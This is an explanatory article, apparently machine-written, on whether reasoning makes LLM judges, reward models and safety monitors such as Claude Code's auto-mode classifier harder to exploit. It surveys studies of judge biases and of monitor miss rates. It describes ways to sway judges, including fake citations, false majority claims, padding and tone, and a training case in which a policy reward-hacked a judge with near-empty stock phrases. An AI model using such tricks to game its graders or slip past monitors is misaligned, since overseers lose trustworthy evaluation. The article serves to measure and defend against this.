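# Whether stronger reasoning makes AI judges and monitors easier to exploit

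## What AI judges and monitors do, and how one is exploited

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts another model's output. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The judge receives one or more outputs and some context, such as a question, grading criteria and perhaps a reference answer, and returns a verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) writes this as R = P(X, C), where X is the set of outputs, C the context and R the evaluation. The verdict is a score or a yes or no for one output, a preference for two, and a ranking for more than two.

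People use AI judges and monitors mostly because human graders are slow and expensive, and no simple program can grade a travel essay or decide whether a shell command goes beyond what a user asked for.

### Three uses

The most familiar use of AI judges is grading benchmarks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this use in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, from creative writing to mathematics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten. A model's score is its average over the 160 turns. To check the judge, they collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the voters dropped to about 70% when the two models being compared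 were close in quality, and approached 100% only when one was plainly better.

A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which case it is called a reward model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a question, and the judge scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps. Because the algorithm uses only the judge's score, a worthless response that scores highly is reinforced as strongly as a good answer with the same score. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replies YES, which gives the policy a reward of 1, or NO, which gives it 0.

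In other designs, the judge labels pairs of responses, which developers use to train a separate reward model, or it checks a response against a list of criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run with about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, in which the judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps. That low cost helps explain why the practice spread. Training and evaluation can also use similar judges. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) used the same prompt template for both, with a small model as the judge in training and a stronger one in evaluation. A policy that learned to exploit flaws in the first judge might therefore get high scores from the second in the same way, though that depends on how far the two models share weaknesses.

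The remaining use is monitoring, in which a judge, called a monitor, watches a model's conduct or messages and flags what looks harmful. Developers now typically have one frontier model review another's actions and the reasoning text behind them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A well-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission for each risky command, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions before a risky action runs and decides whether to block it. The second model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err towards blocking. It reviews the action again, reasoning at length, only if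 that verdict is "block".

Such a monitor can be far from perfect and still improve on the human review it replaces. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command planted among their permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them.

### Two ways to be wrong

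Papers disagree on how to name the four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no verdict. Zhao and colleagues use "false positive" for a bad answer that the judge accepts. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), which studies detectors of unsafe text and unsupported answers, uses it for a harmless item that the detector flags. These are opposite errors, so a reader who applies one definition to a "low false positive rate" reported under the other will mistake a lenient judge for a strict one, or the reverse. The terms in the table avoid this problem.

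| | The judge accepts, or the monitor lets through | The judge rejects, or the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output or harmful conduct | **False acceptance** ("false positive" in papers on judges, "false negative" in papers on detection) | Correct rejection |
| Good output or harmless conduct | Correct acceptance | **False alarm** ("false positive" in papers on detection, "false negative" in papers on judges) |

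The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that get through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags. Papers on detection also report recall, the share of bad outputs that a detector flags. For a monitor, recall is one minus the false acceptance rate.

Adding a reasoning stage to Claude Code's monitor reduced false alarms but let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 10,000 real actions from its own staff, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 8.5% after the quick first stage and 0.4% after the reasoning stage. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the false acceptance rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The reasoning stage sees only the actions that the first stage has flagged, so it can release an action but never add a block. The false acceptance rate therefore could not have fallen, and its rise doesn't show that reasoning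 made the monitor easier to fool. These results also don't show how a reasoning monitor would perform on its own, and 52 cases is a small sample.

### What changes when the judge reasons first

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Ordinary models can do something similar when asked. A reasoning judge writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict ("thinking on"). Another judge, or the same one in a different setting, may give its verdict immediately ("thinking off").

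A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If x is everything in the judge's prompt, including the output being judged, then with thinking off the verdict v comes from the distribution p(v | x). With thinking on, the judge first writes a reasoning text r, drawn from p(r | x), and the verdict then comes from p(v | x, r), so it depends partly on text the judge has just written.

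Chegini and colleagues measured how a model's verdict changes as it reasons. In thinking-off mode, they read the model's probabilities for the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" immediately after the prompt. In thinking-on mode, they read them after the model had finished reasoning. They also cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probabilities at that point. For one harmless input, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end, though the only text added after the input was the model's own reasoning.

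This can help or hurt the person relying on the judge. A judge that works through a calculation may catch an error it would otherwise miss. But r is generated from x, which contains the answer being judged, so whoever wrote that answer can influence the verdict through the reasoning as well as directly.

Both effects appear in an early test by Zheng and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, for 20 verdicts. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, failures fell to 6. But in many cases, GPT-4's own solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. Failures fell to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate session and then showed it that solution as a reference.

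### What counts as exploitation

Someone exploits a judge when they reliably get a wrong verdict from it by changing something unrelated to the quality of the response. A judge that errs at random on hard questions is inaccurate but not exploitable, because nobody can count on its errors. Getting a higher score by improving the response isn't exploitation either, because the higher score is correct.

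In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) test a judge for bias by showing it a prompt, then a version with one irrelevant feature changed and the correctness of the answers unaffected. If the verdicts differ, the judge is biased. Measures of robustness, meaning how far verdicts hold under such changes, build on this comparison.

Some exploits use a bias that the AI judge already has. Ye and colleagues list twelve such biases, including a preference for answers that carry a citation (even an invented one) and for answers that the prompt describes as popular. Verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality, is also of this kind. It can raise a wordy model's benchmark score even if the developers never meant to exploit it.

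In deliberate manipulation, an adversary shapes an output to get a particular verdict. The adversary may exploit a judge's standing bias, or may include text that the judge treats as an instruction instead of as material to assess. Al Masoud and colleagues treat attacks on judges as a separate category in their survey of the security literature.

Training can also expose weaknesses in a judge that nobody was looking for. Zhao and colleagues discovered one when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting these responses, and the policy had drifted towards whatever scored well. The researchers then tested the weakness deliberately by giving the same judge ten nearly empty responses across a set of general questions.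 It accepted them 51.4% of the time on average.

How a judge's weakness arises affects which tests will find it. A fixed set of altered answers will reveal a standing bias, but it may not show what a determined adversary could do. It is even less likely to show what a policy will find after thousands of training updates against that judge. Such training usually leads to reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises without the policy getting better at the task. Reasoning judges are also vulnerable to this.

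### The earlier expectation

For some years the evidence suggested that better models would largely fix these problems. Zheng and colleagues named three biases that later lists still include: position bias (favouring an answer for where it appears), verbosity bias, and self-enhancement bias (favouring one's own answers, also known as self-preference). GPT-4, the strongest judge, did best on the first two. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time, against 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Anthropic's Claude-v1. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list from each answer in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). They reached no firm conclusion on self-preference. GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points more than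 human voters did, but the data were thin and some judges favoured other models too.

A year earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had found something similar for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as this second phase, in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

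For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later damage. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β lets training go further before it starts to do harm. As the proxy reward models grew larger, α stayed roughly constant and β fell steadily, which means larger reward models were harder to over-optimise.

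That study may be a limited guide to today's judges. Its proxies returned only a number, with no reasoning text for a policy to influence, and its gold standard was itself a model. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the trend might not hold for policies that could. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds all three of Zheng's biases in newer judges that handle images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one developer's judge may fail on another's.

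Zheng and colleagues had also recorded a case that neither trend explains. GPT-4 solved an elementary mathematics problem correctly when asked on its own, but misgraded it after being misled by the wrong answers it was shown. This raises the question of whether a judge can become more capable without becoming more reliable. Anyone who pays for a larger judge or longer reasoning in the hope of resisting manipulation is assuming that greater capability will make the judge more reliable.

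## Measuring a judge's accuracy and its resistance to manipulation separately

Testing that assumption requires measuring both the judge's robustness to manipulation and its clean accuracy, which is how often it is right when nobody has tampered with what it reads. Most evaluations still report a single accuracy figure, as Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026). That figure can't show whether a judge is easy to exploit.

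### The procedure

The tester needs a set of questions with two answers each, and must already know which answer is better.

1. Give the judge every pair and record its verdicts. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy.
2. Send exactly the same prompts again. The share of verdicts that stay the same is the consistency rate, CR.
3. Change one thing that has no bearing on quality, such as the order of the answers, and collect the verdicts once more. The share that match step 1 is the robustness rate, RR. The share that are right is the accuracy under manipulation.
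4. Compare RR with CR to find out how many verdicts the change itself moved.

Step 2 is needed because language models usually sample their output, so a judge can return different verdicts on identical prompts. Without a plain repetition, the tester would attribute those differences to the manipulation. In their bias tests, Ye and colleagues reported how often verdicts changed under plain repetition and under manipulation. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) worked out how to combine the two rates in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

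Suppose the change really moves a share b of the verdicts, and chance flips a share r whenever anyone resends a prompt, so that r = 1 − CR. A verdict has only two possible values, so two flips cancel out. If the change and chance act independently, there are four cases:

| Change moves the verdict | Chance flips the verdict | Share of prompts | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (1 − b)(1 − r) | Same verdict |
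| Yes | No | b(1 − r) | Different verdict |
| No | Yes | (1 − b)r | Different verdict |
| Yes | Yes | br | Same verdict |

The share of different verdicts is therefore

1 − RR = b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r = b + r − 2br

Subtracting r, the share that chance flips on a plain repetition, gives

CR − RR = b − 2br = b(1 − 2r) = b(2CR − 1)

so b = (CR − RR) / (2CR − 1).

A judge with a CR of 0.95 and an RR of 0.80 changes 5% of its verdicts when the test is simply repeated and 20% when the manipulation is added, so b is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17. In a test of 600 pairs, the manipulation would move 100 verdicts. Chance would turn 5 of those back and flip 25 of the other 500, so the tester would count 120 changes, compared with 30 in a plain repetition.

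Lukassen and colleagues prefer to report the simple difference CR − RR, which they call the excess. It never overstates b, even if the two causes are not independent, provided that chance flips verdicts on altered prompts as often as on the originals. Dividing the excess by 2CR − 1 requires independence, and overestimates b if the manipulation mostly changes verdicts that chance leaves alone. The division also magnifies sampling noise for inconsistent judges and is undefined at a CR of 0.5, where a second verdict matches the first only half the time. The choice hardly matters for a judge that repeats 99% of its verdicts, but at a CR of 0.91 the excess is about 18% lower than b.

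Leaving out the correction for chance verdict changes can reverse a comparison. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary language-model judges alongside typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. The median decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by RR alone, but in only three when measured by the excess. Most of the decision models almost never change a verdict by chance, and RR alone counts that consistency as robustness.

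### Which answer to alter

A judge may reward or punish a feature, so the tester also has to decide which answer to change. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers. The median decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A tester who had added citations only to worse answers would have concluded that they did no harm or even helped.

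Their five language-model judges from 2026 lost accuracy too. In one set of mathematics and science questions, the judges compared two answers that both reached the correct result, one of which explained it more clearly. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the highest clean accuracy on this set, at 98%, but the second lowest under manipulation, at 81%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 97% to 84%, and GPT-6.1 Sol from 94% to 77%. Some of this loss may reflect less clear explanations rather than bias, because several of the manipulations rewrote the better answer, for instance in an angry or fearful tone.

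### Twelve biases and eighteen judges

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to twelve biases. Seven concern the surface of an answer: its length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery of the user, emotional tone and specific-looking detail. Two concern the surrounding prompt: a claim that most people prefer one answer, and wording that makes the second answer look like a considered revision of the first. The other three are the order of the answers, the writer's stated gender and the writer's stated race.

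The researchers started from pairs of answers that humans had ranked. For the surface biases, a Gemini model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer had the feature and the better one lacked it. A stronger Gemini model then removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. That left 4,504 pairs across the twelve biases. Two human annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the original ranking still held in 97.

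Zhou and colleagues separate bias from plain error by reporting a bias sensitivity rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. Eleven of their judges produce text, and seven are reward models that return only a number. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the table shows half of them.

| Judge | Clean accuracy | Bias sensitivity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
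| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4% | 12.4% | 437 | 340 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus-7B (trained to judge) | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
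| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |

(The reward models score each answer alone, so they took only nine of the twelve tests, with 3,004 pairs.)

Zhou and colleagues conclude that high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Their best evidence is in the last two rows, where two reward models of the same size are equally accurate on clean pairs but one is twice as sensitive to bias as the other. The eleven judges that produce text support the conclusion much less, because ranking them by clean accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by robustness. The main exception, JudgeLM-7B, has an accuracy of 53.4%, barely better than guessing. Clean accuracy predicted robustness fairly well across a wide range of models, but poorly among reward models that all scored between 79% and 83%.

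Overall figures can also hide a particular weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini are almost equally accurate, but lengthening the worse answer overturned 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 11.2% of Claude's.

The bias sensitivity rate isn't corrected for chance, which matters most for the best judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts under manipulation but gained 291, a net loss of about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's net loss was over 21 points. Some of Claude's flips could be ordinary inconsistency, and repeating the same prompts would have shown how many. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because the Skywork reward model, which computes a score without sampling, also flipped in both directions, 288 times one way and 243 the other.

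Zhou and colleagues also found that reasoning judges were less biased than the others. The three they name (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) have the lowest sensitivity among judges that produce text, but they are also far more capable than most of the models ranked below them. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which the researchers do not count as a reasoning judge, is level with o4-mini. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. That would require testing the same model with thinking on and off.

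The researchers then trained judges on examples of these biases and showed that robustness can change while clean accuracy barely moves. Training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's sensitivity from 26.9% to 10.8%, while its clean accuracy went from 71.8% to 72.1%. The same training without the biased examples reduced sensitivity only to 20.7%. But the trained judge was right more often on manipulated pairs (77.4%) than on clean ones. A judge that had learned to ignore confident wording or attractive formatting should score about the same on both. In most of these tests, the suspicious feature always belongs to the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to penalize it wherever it appears. It would then underrate good answers with attractive formatting, and the benchmark would not show this.

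To test the effect of model size, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the same way. Clean accuracy rose with size for both kinds of judge. Bias sensitivity fell noticeably with size in judges that produce text, and stayed low and roughly flat in reward models. All of these judges had received the anti-bias training, so the result may not hold for models used as released.

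### The best judge overall is not always the best for the job

Li and colleagues break performance down further into eight conditions. Four cover different errors in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an excessive claim or a missing qualification. Three test robustness to changes in style, length and order, and one covers the quality of the judge's explanation. In the robustness conditions, a judge gets credit only if it is right both before and after the change. This rule denies credit to a judge that is wrong both times, which would have a perfect RR. But it also makes the score depend on accuracy, so a low score can result from a lack of knowledge as well as from bias.

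Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of seven judges on 245 hard items, scoring 89.7% overall and ranking first in five of the eight conditions. But it scored 59.2% on missing qualifications, behind the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 70.5%. The researchers had selected these items because at least one of the judges got them wrong, which could distort the comparison, so they tried another 139 items built without reference to those mistakes.

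Sonnet again came first overall, with 76.3%. Its gap to Haiku on omissions nearly disappeared, but both scored poorly, Sonnet with 36.7% and Haiku with 33.3%. Llama-3.3-70B (56.7%) and GPT-4o-mini (51.7%) scored highest on omissions, though they ranked fifth and last overall. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o-mini's second place isn't evidence of skill. Sonnet may have done worse than guessing, which is more worrying, but there were only 30 omission items and its 95% interval runs from 23% to 52%. Anyone using a judge to grade legal or medical answers, where a missing qualification can be the only thing wrong, should test how well it catches omissions.

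Li and colleagues also compared judges' scores on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objective labels, and JudgeBench-Pro, a counterpart with biasing features added. Averaged over three conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.9 points lower on JudgeBench-Pro, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.0 points lower. On reasoning questions, Haiku scored 70.4% on JudgeBench to Llama-3.3-70B's 54.6%, but only about 24% on JudgeBench-Pro to Llama's 38%. In the test that swaps the order of the answers, the ranking of all seven judges stayed the same. JudgeBench has 350 pairs and JudgeBench-Pro has 1,178, so the comparison does not test identical items before and after manipulation.

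### Capability and robustness in agents

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether general capability predicts robustness in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It did not test judges, so its results apply here only by analogy.

The study tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. One benchmark covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and the other covers tool use across software applications. Each task had twelve altered versions, with missing, irrelevant or wrong information in the user's message, the procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Every model did worse on the altered tasks. On average, models lost 21.8% of their original score on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the tool-use tasks.

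More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used, but lost 4.4% and 46.6% on the professional tasks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had identical clean scores on those tasks (64.0) but lost 15.5% and 43.1%.

Ten models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the three most capable lost less than half as much as the rest on average. Each model attempted each clean task only once, so a lucky clean run would exaggerate its later loss. Still, a model's rank on one benchmark barely predicted its rank on the other, which is a good reason to measure robustness on the task in question.

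The choice of test also affects the results for monitors. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Two judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers, first as written and then with padding added to the worse answer.

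| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Consistency rate (CR) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Robustness rate (RR) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Share of verdicts the padding really moves (b) | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy with padding | 68% | 80% |

Judge A is 6 points more accurate than Judge B on clean pairs but 12 points less accurate on padded ones. Judge B changed 14% of its verdicts after the padding, but it also changes 10% when it judges the same pairs again without padding, so the padding itself had little effect on its verdicts.

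The better choice depends on how often padded answers appear. If a share m of the pairs contain one, Judge A's accuracy is 90 − 22m per cent and Judge B's is 84 − 4m per cent. The two are equal when m is one third. Judge A is probably better for grading answers that nobody has tried to inflate. In reinforcement learning, m would rise as the policy learned to pad.

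## Whether to let the judge reason before its verdict

Zhou and colleagues could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability, but two other studies compared the same model with thinking on and off. Thinking helped in both studies, though the benefit ranged from large to almost none depending on the manipulation.

### The case for thinking

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each of which can run with thinking on or off. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and saw every pair in both orders. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes. The table shows results for the largest model, with computation relative to the plain prompt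 with thinking off.

| Qwen3-4B as judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Off, with seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Off, with grading criteria | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Off, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4× |
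| Thinking on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Thinking produced larger gains than any of the prompting methods and used far less computation than worked examples. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference answers, and the computation figure appears to exclude what it used.) The exception was safety, where written grading criteria beat thinking by almost 8 points, probably because a safety verdict applies a policy and the criteria state that policy.

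On ordinary chat, the thinking and non-thinking judges nearly always agreed. On hard chat, where answers differ subtly, the thinking judge alone was right on 22.5% of items, and the non-thinking judge alone was right on 4.0%.

Jayarao and colleagues also found that a judge needs a minimum capability. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety in both modes, which they describe as worse than random. With thinking on, it gave no verdict in the required format on 7.0% of hard chat items and 4.3% of safety items. If those failures were counted as errors, the model was right on almost exactly half of the verdicts it did give, no better than guessing. Thinking raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on hard chat from 46.6% to 60.1%.

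For robustness, the researchers inserted irrelevant cues into a sample of 1,000 items and recorded how often the 4-billion judge kept its verdict.

| Change to the prompt | Verdict kept, thinking off | Verdict kept, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named source (Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert) | 91.2% | 93.2% |
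| Writer's gender, race or health status | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about volunteering | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Padding the worse answer gave a similar gain. The only notable losses came from the named source, where consistency fell on ordinary chat (97.7% to 96.9%) and hard chat (85.7% to 83.7%).

These figures are not corrected for chance. The researchers did not repeat the unaltered prompts, and they used different sampling settings with thinking on and off, so some of the gain may just be less random variation. The irrelevant sentence provides a rough baseline for that variation. The majority claim changed 2.6 points more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence when thinking was off, and 2.0 points more when it was on. Thinking seems to have made this judge steadier overall, which helps anyone relying on it, but only slightly more resistant to majority opinion in particular.

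### The case for caution

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared two reasoning models with related non-reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a Llama model trained to imitate R1 ("R1-70b") with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was also a non-reasoning model. The tests used four sets of 100 answer pairs with preference labels and four sets of 100 factual questions with ten options each. Wang and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the results.

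In the majority test, the prompt falsely stated that most people favoured a wrong answer. On one preference dataset, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that reasoning models are no more robust than ordinary ones.

Their figures don't quite support that, because V3 fell further on the same set, from 70% to 25%. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the four sets of each kind. The authority columns cover cases where a wrong answer came with a false citation or expert endorsement.

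| Judge | Majority, preference | Majority, factual | Authority, preference | Authority, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |

In both model families, false majorities on preference questions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by less than the non-reasoning model's, but still by a lot. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, lost the least, so the choice of model mattered more here than whether it reasoned.

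Majority claims greatly reduced accuracy on preference questions but had almost no effect on factual ones. On the factual questions, ordinary models resisted this cue about as well as reasoning models did, although Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models as particularly resilient there. R1's advantage was that it answered more questions correctly even without the cue. The two kinds of question also differ in format, since the preference questions had two options and the factual ones had ten. A report of what most people prefer is also arguably relevant evidence when the question is which answer people would prefer, even if this report was false.

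Authority cues had the opposite pattern. They hardly lowered accuracy on preference questions and often raised it. On factual questions, R1's accuracy fell from 69% to 52% in history but only from 94% to 91% in mathematics. R1-70b lost more accuracy than ordinary Llama, the study's clearest case of a reasoning model doing worse than its non-reasoning relative. The published examples suggest that the cues varied in strength. One attaches a book reference to an answer, while another has a Harvard professor state which option is correct.

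Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models favour the later answer, but R1 does so less than V3, its non-reasoning relative. On the set where R1 did worst, it was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first, compared with 93% and 39% for V3. Averaged over the four preference sets, the gap was 11 points for R1 and about 35 for V3. The preference for later answers therefore looks like a DeepSeek trait that reasoning reduces. On mathematics and chemistry questions, moving the correct option to the first or last place changed R1's accuracy by about a point at most.

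These results come from small samples. Before any manipulation, R1's accuracy on the chemistry questions was 76% in the majority test and 91% in the authority test, a gap of 15 points. Differences of a few points between judges therefore mean little, but noise of that size can't explain a 36-point fall.

### Fake citations and newer models

The most recent evidence comes from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026). The study includes GPT-5.6 with reasoning on and off, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking, Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking, and fourteen decision models, which write no text.

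Thinking raised GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench from 84.4% to 93.1%. It also reduced position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 9.7% of verdicts with thinking off and 1.4% with thinking on.

However, every generative judge changed roughly 30% of its verdicts when the worse answer cited an invented book or web address.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a fake book | Verdicts changed by a fake web address |
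|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, thinking off | 33% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6, thinking on | 29% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking on | 31% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 31% | 28% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 24% | 17% |

(Subramanian also tested fake quotations, but an audit found that only 6% of those rewrites preserved the content of the answer, so that result is unreliable.)

The 4-point gain from thinking on fake books is only about six verdicts, because the sample had 150 pairs. The comparison also isn't exact, because the thinking judges saw each pair in one order while the other judges saw it in both. Subramanian ran the generative judges' prompts only once, but chance is unlikely to explain much of the 30%. In a separate set of pairs, lengthening the worse answer changed only 3% of GPT-5.6's verdicts, with or without thinking.

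Kev-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that does no reasoning, changed a smaller share of its verdicts than Opus. So did most of the other decision models with published results on this test, which changed between 18% and 28%. That doesn't make them safer judges. The citation was always on the worse answer, so the test can't detect a tendency to mark answers down for including a citation, which Lukassen and colleagues found in decision models. Kev-4B also changed 38.6% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the answers swapped places.

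Thinking did little to reduce the effect of tone either. After a rewrite made the better answer sound angry without changing its content, GPT-5.6 kept only 9% of its verdicts with thinking off and 14% with it on. Some users would count an angry tone as a real fault, so not all of these changed verdicts reflect bias.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about what each study counts as robust. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking improved a judge, while Wang and colleagues found that reasoning judges were still susceptible to bias. Both can be true of the same judge. If it loses 20 points to bias where a related non-reasoning judge loses 32, it is more robust but still biased.

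The type of cue better explains when reasoning helps. A judge that works through a problem can reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on which answer came first, which would explain why reasoning reduces position bias so much. But reasoning gives the judge no new information about whether a cited book exists, so it can't check for an invented one unless it can look the source up.

The task matters for a similar reason. In the Qwen3 tests, thinking raised consistency under a majority claim by 11 points on reasoning questions and by about 1 point on ordinary chat, though chat had little room to improve. On a reasoning question, the judge can check the majority's claim against its own calculation, which it can't do on a matter of taste.

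Model size is at most a partial explanation. Jayarao and colleagues measured robustness only at 4 billion parameters, where a judge without thinking makes many errors that thinking can correct. But thinking also reduced position bias in the far stronger GPT-5.6, and fake citations still swayed Opus despite its greater capability.

The comparisons also differ in what they hold fixed. The Qwen3 and GPT-5.6 results each compare one model in two modes, so they are the best evidence of what switching modes does. R1 and V3 differ in training as well as in reasoning. Opus and Kev-4B differ in nearly everything, so the gap between them is almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning.

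On this evidence, the judge should reason before its verdict when an answer can be checked by working it out and the model is capable enough to do so. Reasoning is a poor defence against claims about who wrote an answer, who endorses it or how many people like it. If the person running the judge controls the prompt, leaving such claims out is safer than relying on the judge to disregard them.

### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

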